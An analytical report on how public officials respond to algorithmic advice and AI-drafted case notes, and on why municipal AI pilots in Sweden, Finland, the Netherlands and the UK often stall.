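Citizens treated the algorithm and the experts alike, while civil servants trusted the algorithm less. Neither result supports the idea that people defer to advice because it comes from a machine.

The experiment does not show that these participants were good at spotting errors, because it had no correct answer. Participants were told that the score predicted performance with 95 percent accuracy. If that were true, the roughly nine in ten who rejected it may have been making the wrong choice. The contradictory evidence was also hard to overlook, because it was in the same small table as the score. A busy housing officer may have to open another file to find a contradiction. Participants who sided with a written assessment in front of them might not have gone looking for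 one.

The results on selective adherence changed between experiments. In the second, the lowest-scoring teacher had either a typical Dutch surname or a Moroccan one. Among participants of Dutch descent, 12.3 percent dismissed her when the name was Moroccan and 8.6 percent when it was Dutch. The evidence for this difference was fairly weak by the usual statistical standard, and the pattern appeared with both human and algorithmic advice. Civil servants dismissed the teacher less often when the name was Moroccan (5 percent) than when it was Dutch (8.3 percent).

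The timing probably explains much of this. The Dutch government had resigned in January 2021 over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities used an algorithm that took nationality into account and wrongly accused many families of fraud. Tax staff had manually checked the applications that the algorithm flagged, but this did not prevent the harm. A third of the civil servants in the experiment named the scandal when asked for an example of a public algorithm. Those who had not previously known that public bodies used algorithms showed no clear difference in trust between the algorithm and the experts. The civil servants' caution may therefore have been a temporary reaction to recent news, and they may also have given the answers they thought were expected.

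Seeing a score can also make staff less likely to rely on a stereotype. In the Colorado trial, teams without the score investigated low-scoring Black children much more often than other low-scoring children, and the gap largely disappeared when teams could see the score. The trial included only 170 Black children, so this finding needs repeating elsewhere.

### Dutch police officers and surprising advice

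Officials can be selective about which advice they accept, even without any prejudice about the person concerned. In *Just Like I Thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave Dutch police officers advice that either matched or contradicted their professional judgement. The 124 officers belonged to the national police but worked in four local departments. In May and June 2021, they judged 294 scenarios, each about a burglary, a cash-machine robbery or a stabbing.

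In each scenario, a mock AI system predicted the offender's escape route and recommended one of two places for the officer to go. The researchers had asked other officers which place they would expect. For example, robbers who attack cash machines usually drive off on the motorway, so advice to go to a spot near the motorway matched the officers' judgement, while advice to go to a spot on another road contradicted it. Some participants also received a one-sentence explanation of the advice.

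Officers rated advice that matched their own judgement as somewhat more trustworthy than advice that contradicted it. When the advice came without an explanation, they rated matching advice 5.3 out of 7 on average and contradictory advice 4.7. Officers who trusted a piece of advice more were more likely to follow it. Adding an explanation had no clear effect on trust, although the study may have been too small to detect a slight one.

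The experiment did not test whether officers could recognise bad advice, because neither place was the right answer. Distrusting advice that contradicts their instinct would protect the public when the system is wrong and their instinct is right. But if the robber had taken the back road, the same distrust would have sent them to the motorway. According to this experiment, officials trust a tool least when it gives them information they lack, which is when it is most useful.

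### Do these findings apply to AI-written notes?

An official can compare a single score with her own view of the whole case, but an AI-drafted case note may contain one false sentence among 40 accurate ones, all written in the same confident style. If the tool has left out something a child said, nothing on the page shows the omission.

The research on scores may give too favourable a picture for another reason. As De-Arteaga and colleagues point out, studies have found automation bias mostly in tasks with a knowable right answer, such as reading a cockpit display or diagnosing a patient. People have tended to reject a machine's advice when the task is to predict the future, as it is with child welfare scores. Checking a case note is a task of the first kind, because a client either mentioned suicide or did not. Staff who are sceptical of a prediction may therefore be less sceptical of a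 case note, although this is an inference from other kinds of work.

Someone checking a note has only some of the sources of information that helped Allegheny's staff. The social worker was at the visit, and that evening her memory may be better evidence than any database. A week and 15 visits later, it may no longer be, and the draft may have influenced what she remembers. A manager who approves the note was not at the visit. Neither can look up what the family said unless the council has kept the recording.

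The police experiment suggests that false sentences would be hardest to catch when they fit what the official already believes. If a social worker already suspects that a father drinks, an invented remark about his drinking will look like something she heard. She will probably pause at a remark that contradicts her view of the family, but she might then delete it even if the father really said it.

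On the other hand, a social worker signs the note as her own, and research that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite has found that being accountable to others reduces automation bias. The social workers the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed in 2025 caught serious fabrications by the tool, although some spent only a couple of minutes checking. But they could describe only the errors that they or a colleague had found, so even honest interviews cannot show what share of errors staff miss.

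Better models will make errors rarer, which may also make people less careful. Suppose one draft in 20 contains a serious error and a careful social worker catches 90 percent of these errors. Five in every 1,000 drafts then reach the files with a serious error. If a better tool makes such an error in one draft in 500 and she has stopped checking, two in every 1,000 do. The files are more accurate overall, but nobody catches the errors that remain, and a false report of suicidal thoughts harms the person concerned as much as before.

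### What would settle the question

Green (2022) argues that a public body should have to produce evidence that its proposed human oversight works before it adopts an algorithm. Few of the measures managers already collect would count as evidence. Override rates do not, for the reasons above, and neither do logs showing that someone opened every draft.

For risk scores, an agency could ask staff to record a provisional decision before they see the score and a final one afterwards. The difference would show how much the score influenced them, which staff cannot reliably report in an interview. Experienced reviewers who have not seen the scores could then judge a random sample of cases. The sample would have to include decisions where staff followed the score as well as those where they overruled it, because any errors staff missed would be in the cases where they followed it. Where reviewers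 disagree with one another, the agency should not count either decision as an error.

Researchers could use actors to test whether social workers notice errors in AI-written notes, since planting false sentences in real children's files would be indefensible. Social workers would visit an acted family, then receive a draft with known faults, such as a wrong name, an invented remark and a missing disclosure. Some would check it the same day and others a week later, with either two minutes or unlimited time, and with or without the recording. The researchers would count the faults each person found, the correct sentences they made wrong and the minutes they took. If staff caught 140 of 200 planted faults, the true detection rate would probably lie between about 64 and 76 percent, or in a somewhat wider range if each person checked several drafts.

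Another group should write their notes by hand after the same visits, because people also mishear, forget and fill gaps with what they expected. Without that comparison, a council would know how many errors staff miss in AI drafts but not whether its old records were more accurate.

An acted visit is calmer than a real working day, and people check more carefully when they know they are in a study. So a council could also compare a random sample of finished notes with their recordings, if the families agree. It would have to do this before the recordings are deleted, which in Dumfries and Galloway means within 90 days.

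## Why do pilots often fail to become daily practice?

Many AI tools in local government fall out of use before councils can complete checks such as comparing finished notes with recordings, or never spread far beyond their first users. In Dumfries and Galloway, for example, most staff trained on Magic Notes were not using it regularly after nine or ten months.

It is unclear how often pilots stall. In autumn 2024 AI Sweden, the country's national centre for applied AI, counted 1,008 AI initiatives in 263 of Sweden's 290 municipalities, but the count could not show why some succeeded and others did not. The four main explanations for why pilots stall lead to different predictions.

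| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| The organisation lacked capacity | The tool does well in tests but stops when the money, the staff or the responsible manager goes |
| The tool did not work well enough | Results stay poor even with good data and trained users |
| Staff did not want it | People with access and training keep to the old way of working |
| Staff were already using something else | Few people log in to the official tool, but many do the same task with another one |

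Several of these reasons can apply to the same project. Suppose a city tests an assistant that drafts letters for housing officers. The tool lacks the local rules on missed viewings, so officers have to correct most of its drafts. The only employee who could add those rules leaves, and the city does not replace her. The officers go back to ChatGPT. The project manager, who sees only that few people log in, reports that staff are resisting change. An interviewer would hear different explanations from the officers, the former employee and the project manager.

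### Thirty interviews in Swedish municipalities

AI Sweden tried to explain the differences between projects with the help of students at the University of Gothenburg, who held 30 semi-structured interviews in autumn 2024. The students spoke to project managers, IT specialists, heads of services and others with direct knowledge of municipal AI projects. The projects were funded through Kraftsamlingen, a national programme that AI Sweden ran with the innovation agency Vinnova from 2022 to 2025.

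AI Sweden's *Lärdomar från Kraftsamlingen* (2025) mostly supports the first explanation. Almost all the municipalities had started without enough expertise. Projects without their own budget lost out to more urgent work. Nobody had a clear mandate to lead the work, so departments started projects separately and then argued about who was responsible for them. One interviewee pointed out that municipalities have to provide childcare and elderly care but have no formal duty to work on AI.

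Trying a tool was much easier than introducing it. One municipality needed only a few hours to test whether a language model could summarise an invented conversation between a social worker and a client. To use the model with real clients, the municipality would have to comply with data protection law and show that the summaries were reliable. Some municipalities chose projects with less sensitive data to avoid long legal reviews. This helps a pilot start but can postpone the hardest legal work until the municipality wants to use the tool in a service such as child protection.

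Municipalities that ran projects together could test tools sooner, often with outside funding. AI Sweden warns that these projects may get stuck at the pilot stage when the funding ends, and may come to nothing if nobody takes over running the tool.

Rebecka Lönnroth, who leads AI Sweden's work on public sector adoption, commented on the results in AI Sweden's *Large interview study on municipal AI usage* (2025). "There is some talk about pilot cemeteries," she said, though the phrase does not come from the municipal interviews. She was partly defending pilots, because she thinks the public sector has to explore what the technology is good for. She sees waste when nobody plans at the start how to introduce the tool if it works, or when a municipality repeats a test that another has already done.

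Interviewees also described staff resistance and fear of making mistakes. One thought the biggest obstacle was people and services that had no reason to innovate and wanted to stay where they felt safe. That may be true of some staff, but it is a project participant's view of colleagues. The study includes little testimony from frontline employees who tried a tool and gave it up, possibly for good reasons.

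AI Sweden ran the programme it was studying, and the interviewees had received money through it, so both had some interest in a favourable account. The students asked about technical as well as organisational obstacles, which gave interviewees a chance to blame the tools. But their list of questions did not include whether staff already used other AI tools, so the fourth explanation was less likely to come up.

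Some projects did continue. In AI Sweden's *Collaboration for AI in Municipalities and Civil Society* (2026), a representative of Lidingö, a municipality near Stockholm, reports that it has expanded its service for masking sensitive details in documents and is developing a document search tool from a prototype built in the project. Six charities built a tool to analyse their chats with children and young people, then found new funding and now use it, though they expect to have to update it soon. Linköping had made learning the main goal of its social services project. Its representative said that the municipality must be prepared to commit both money and staff to running digital tools.

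These cases fit the capacity explanation, because the tools that lasted had someone to pay for them and develop them further. But AI Sweden chose the examples from the 33 projects the programme funded, so they may not be typical.

*AI transformation in the public sector* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from four AI cases in a medium-sized Swedish municipality. It identifies gaps in knowledge, limited resources and difficulty integrating AI as the main barriers. The researchers spent a year and a half inside the municipality and took part in daily work, which gave them more evidence than interviews alone. They also helped develop the municipality's AI strategy, so they were not entirely outside observers.

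### Svea, an assistant with more than 120 owners

Swedish public bodies have tried to solve the capacity problem by sharing Svea, a chat assistant that summarises and drafts text and can search an organisation's own documents. It runs on servers in Sweden, and AI Sweden coordinates its development. According to AI Sweden's *Impact report 2025*, 55 municipalities, regions and government agencies took part in 2025, and more than 65 others were joining in 2026.

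*Hello! I’m Svea*, a master's thesis in management, draws on 20 semi-structured interviews and 26 observations of the Svea project. It concludes that Svea gives the participating organisations something in common to work on, but only with continuous "brokerage", in which people carry knowledge from one organisation to another and adapt it on the way. These brokers are necessary because the organisations differ in their experience of AI and in how they govern it, so an explanation that makes sense in a large city may be of little use in a small municipality.

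Katarina Lagerqvist, the chief digital officer of Kristinehamn, told AI Sweden that all the municipalities in Värmland county had joined the Svea project thanks to knowledge she had passed on to them. This kind of knowledge sharing can easily stop when a project's funding ends, because it doesn't come with the software.

Svea's users also needed more help than they would with an ordinary new program. In AI Sweden's *Lessons learned from Svea* (2025), project manager Jonatan Permert says they were often at "an early beginner level" with generative AI. Many public employees work away from a desk and mainly use a phone, which makes a tool for long documents less convenient. Secrecy rules prevented the developers from reading users' chats, so they had to find other ways to learn what people wanted from the assistant.

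AI Sweden reports that about 80 percent of the people using the prototype said it saved them time. This is the project's own figure and excludes anyone who had stopped using the prototype or never started.

By October 2025, thousands of people were using the Svea prototype in their daily work, but it was not yet a permanent service. A third phase was due to run until October 2026, according to Vinnova's *Phase 3*. AI Sweden's *A shared digital assistant for the public sector* lists the promised results as recommendations, legal frameworks and technical documents on how to set up a permanent national service, rather than the service itself. Staff can therefore come to rely on a tool before anyone has agreed who will run it.

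Capacity best explains Svea's slow progress, but Svea also faces some competition. Permert worried that many public bodies were building their own chatbots and transcription tools to meet the same needs. If a municipality already has one of these, its staff may have little reason to learn Svea as well.

### A Finnish project that outlived its results

Permert has also said that "the technology itself is not the biggest obstacle" and that public bodies need large-scale change management. Lönnroth drew much the same conclusion from the whole Swedish programme. They may well be right, but people who run a project might say this even when the tool is the problem, and two Finnish researchers saw a team do so.

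*Shaky Technology, Steady Momentum* (Choroszewicz and Rannisto, 2026) summarises the researchers' article in the journal *Big Data & Society* about a generative AI tool meant to help benefit claims specialists find the right rule in a large, scattered and constantly changing collection of guidance. The researchers do not name the public body, and describe it only as "a Finnish public sector institution" in a conference abstract, *Boundary work and justification practices around GenAI in the Finnish public sector* (Choroszewicz and Rannisto, 2024). It may not be part of local government, so the study is better evidence about how public AI projects continue than about municipalities.

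*Generative AI projects persist in public administration*, from the University of Eastern Finland, describes a project that researchers followed for nearly a year and a half through observation and interviews. The tool repeatedly fell short on accuracy, precision and consistency, but each time the team began another round of testing. The researchers identified nine justifications that kept the project going. Five concerned the tool, which was supposed to be efficient, save money, improve staff wellbeing, make decisions fairer and be something people wanted. The other four were that speed, boldness and experimentation are good in themselves and that setbacks are a normal part of learning.

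Choroszewicz and Rannisto think the combination of efficiency, staff wellbeing and fairness was especially persuasive in a Nordic welfare state. A manager who doubted the savings could still support the project because it might relieve overworked staff or treat claimants more equally. People could agree on these benefits before the tool worked, even though all three depended on it working.

As the tool kept failing, the team increasingly blamed insufficient user training, poor prompts, documents in the wrong format, or an organisation that was not ready for AI. These explanations were hard to disprove because nobody could see exactly why the tool had given a bad answer. The team also expected outside improvements in language models to solve the problem, but this hope "proved wrong several times".

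In the table at the start, this case would come under tools that did not work well enough, yet the project continued without succeeding. The researchers also describe a divide between the innovators and the claims specialists over whose judgement should count. Innovators can mistake a specialist's distrust of an inaccurate tool for unwillingness to change, so reports of unwilling staff may be evidence of a poor tool.

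Sometimes the organisation is at fault, though. A tool that searches official guidance will give wrong answers if the guidance is out of date or contradicts itself. The team could have tested for this by having experienced specialists write 200 questions and agree on the answers. If the tool got 140 right, staff could then correct and reformat the relevant documents and run the same questions again. A rise to 190 would suggest that the documents were the main problem, while a rise to only 146 would suggest that it was mostly the tool. The team could also compare the tool's answers when ordinary users and an expert each type the same questions, which would show how much training could help.

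The Finnish team was already describing a year of fieldwork by July 2024, so newer models might do much better than those it used. Putting a fixed set of questions to each model would also make this easy to check. Without such a set, each new model is a reason to continue the pilot, regardless of how the last one did.

### Amsterdam's decision to stop

Amsterdam gave up an algorithm called Smart Check after working on it for several years. The city wanted it to identify social assistance applications that needed further investigation. According to the city's entry in the Dutch government's register of algorithms, the model was trained on past cases and used 15 data points. An employee of the city's enforcement department for work and income checked the applications it flagged.

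MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw investigated Smart Check after the city disclosed several versions of the model and data on how it had assessed real applicants. According to their account, republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, the experiment dates back to 2021. The first tests produced biased results, so the city revised the model and then piloted it on live applications. Some biases remained in the pilot, including one against women. The reporters write that the city found the system was "still not fair and effective" and abandoned it.

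Smart Check is the clearest case of a tool that did not work well enough. Lack of capacity is a poor explanation, because the city had spent a great deal of time and money on the project and followed the recommended practices for responsible AI. The reporters do not attribute the project's end to caseworkers refusing to use the tool, and staff had no consumer version to use instead.

The live pilot was essential because a model that developers have adjusted to treat groups fairly in old records may behave differently with new applicants. The city had also written in the register that it would decide after the pilot whether this way of working was better for Amsterdam's residents. The Finnish team had no such point at which poor results would count against continuing. Anyone counting pilots that never became permanent would class Smart Check as a failure, although the pilot served its purpose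 of testing whether the city should continue.

Other municipalities can learn from this without repeating it. *Municipalities Enacting Algorithms* (Wieringa, 2025) draws on four years of contact with Dutch municipalities and sorts their strategies into frontrunners, fast fashionistas, conscientious cat-observers and slowpokes. The third name seems to come from a Dutch expression for waiting to see what happens. Wieringa suggests that waiting in this way may suit municipalities that are just starting, given the current demand for responsible and accountable algorithms. A municipality with no pilots may therefore be making a deliberate choice, and the number of tools in use is a poor measure of how well it is doing.

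### Daily use without an official project

By contrast, staff often start using general writing tools before their employer decides what to do about them. In the EU part of the survey by Esnaashari and colleagues, 65 percent of public sector workers used generative AI, but only 19 percent said their organisation had adopted it.

In the United States, MissionSquare Research Institute surveyed about 2,000 state and local government employees. Its senior researcher Gerald Young described the results in *AI Is Already in the Local Government Workplace*, published by ICMA, an association of city and county managers. About a third of respondents said their employer had told them to use AI, while more than half said using it was their team's own preference. About 60 percent had received no training from their employer. Between 15 and 20 percent did not know whether their organisation regulated or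 prohibited AI, and 28 percent said that AI results were rarely or never reviewed.

But their employers may have provided or approved many of the tools these teams chose, so a team's own preference does not necessarily mean informal use. Young said that use was split roughly equally among applications built for a particular government, tools from another government or association, and commercial products.

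The Dutch figures seem more dramatic but are weaker evidence. NL Times' *Over half of municipal workers are using AI* (2025) reports that 55 percent of municipal employees use AI tools on their own initiative. The research firm Motivaction got this figure by surveying municipal IT decision-makers, so it is probably managers' estimate of what their colleagues do. The estimate could be too low, because staff have reasons to hide such use. But the survey's sponsor, the digital infrastructure company Uniserver, had an interest in making uncontrolled use look common, since it used the results to recommend private AI systems on Dutch infrastructure. The same article reports that 55 percent of municipalities have an AI policy and support their staff with training, so many of these employees do have some rules to follow.

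The managers' answers about their own knowledge are more reliable. Sixty-three percent said they did not know how AI tools handled data about residents and the organisation, and 81 percent doubted that their municipality's use of AI complied sufficiently with the law.

*The adoption of Generative AI in EU public administrations* (Mikalef, Medaglia and colleagues, 2026), a European Commission study, gives some idea of why staff may prefer their own tools even when an official one exists. The researchers held 31 semi-structured interviews in eight administrations between March and November 2025. The interviewees included project managers, data scientists, policy officers and senior managers who had worked on generative AI projects. Copenhagen and Helsinki were the only municipalities. The other administrations were Catalonia's regional government, national bodies in Germany, Greece, Italy and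 Norway, and the European Commission itself.

Interviewees mostly used generative AI to write, summarise and find their way through long documents. Those whose employer provided a tool often compared it unfavourably with commercial ones. One called the internal tool "basically a ChatGPT clone", while a policy officer said that commercial tools could do a lot more. Part of the difference arose because employers had deliberately limited the tools' functions or the kinds of data staff could enter, to reduce risk. Some staff switched between internal and commercial tools depending on the task, and some without an official tool used personal accounts. A data scientist suspected that this "grey area use" was "very significant", but the interviews could not measure it.

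An official pilot of a writing assistant often has to compete with a commercial product that staff already know. An employer that counts only logins to its own tool may conclude that staff do not want AI. Mikalef and colleagues recommend secure tools that are also easy to use, because otherwise staff will probably keep using the commercial ones.

They describe a typical order in which individuals experiment first, the organisation then provides approved tools and training, and some organisations later redesign their work around AI. They stress that not every administration or department needs to go through all the stages. A planning office may need only a tool that summarises objections, in which case stopping there is not a failure.

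None of these studies shows that informal use ended a particular pilot. Informal use could plausibly explain low use of general assistants, but it is a poor explanation for low use of tools with no consumer equivalent, such as Smart Check. Mikalef and colleagues attribute stalled pilots to governance constraints, infrastructure gaps and organisational resistance. They do not consider that some of the tools may not have been good enough, although their interviewees complained about the limits of internal tools.

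### What council staff said in October 2026

The most recent testimony suggests that councils often could not tell which explanation applied. ai@cam's *What does it take for local government to use AI well?* (2026) summarises a University of Cambridge workshop for local government staff with AI projects in customer contact, planning, housing and council operations. The organisers wrote the summary, which does not give the number of participants or separate their views from the organisers'.

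Participants repeatedly mentioned weak evaluation, which can count the time a tool saves but miss the work it moves to another team. For example, a housing chatbot could reduce calls to the contact centre while housing officers spend longer correcting what it told tenants. The contact centre would want to expand the pilot because calls had fallen, while the housing officers would want to end it because of the extra work.

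Some work that looked routine also turned out to depend on conversations between colleagues or on unwritten workarounds. A small pilot may not reveal this if the volunteers are experienced staff who handle exceptions without thinking. The tool can then appear to get worse when new employees or another office start using it, although the software has not changed. ai@cam recommends that councils study how a service works before deciding where AI fits.

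Councils also lacked evidence from suppliers about where their products fail. They needed people who could map a process, buy well and manage change, not only people who understood AI. These are mostly shortages of capacity, but they also make poor tools harder to detect, so a council may wrongly conclude that capacity is its only problem.

### Going back to the projects afterwards

Kraftsamlingen would be a good program to study further, because its 33 projects started with public funding that has since ended. A researcher with no connection to AI Sweden could ask every project how many people still use the tool and who pays for it. Where a project stopped, the researcher would need to see its test results and interview the intended users as well as the project manager. The users could also say how they do the task now and which AI tools, if any, they use for it.

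This study would be small, but it would cover failed projects as well as those AI Sweden chose to describe. If most of the abandoned tools had passed a fair test, that would strongly support the Swedish project leaders' view that the obstacles are organisational. Their view would remain plausible but unproven if most of the tools had never been properly tested.

Likewise, if a permanent operator takes over Svea and use still falls, lack of funding will no longer be a convincing explanation. Researchers could then compare municipalities that kept a local broker with those that did not, and check which ones already had another assistant.

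Councils could make new pilots easier to interpret by writing down, before they start, what result would make them stop, which manager will run the tool if it passes, and what budget that manager will have for the following year. They should also ask staff which AI tools they already use for the task. The answers will probably have to be anonymous, since some staff would otherwise be admitting to using tools their employer has banned.
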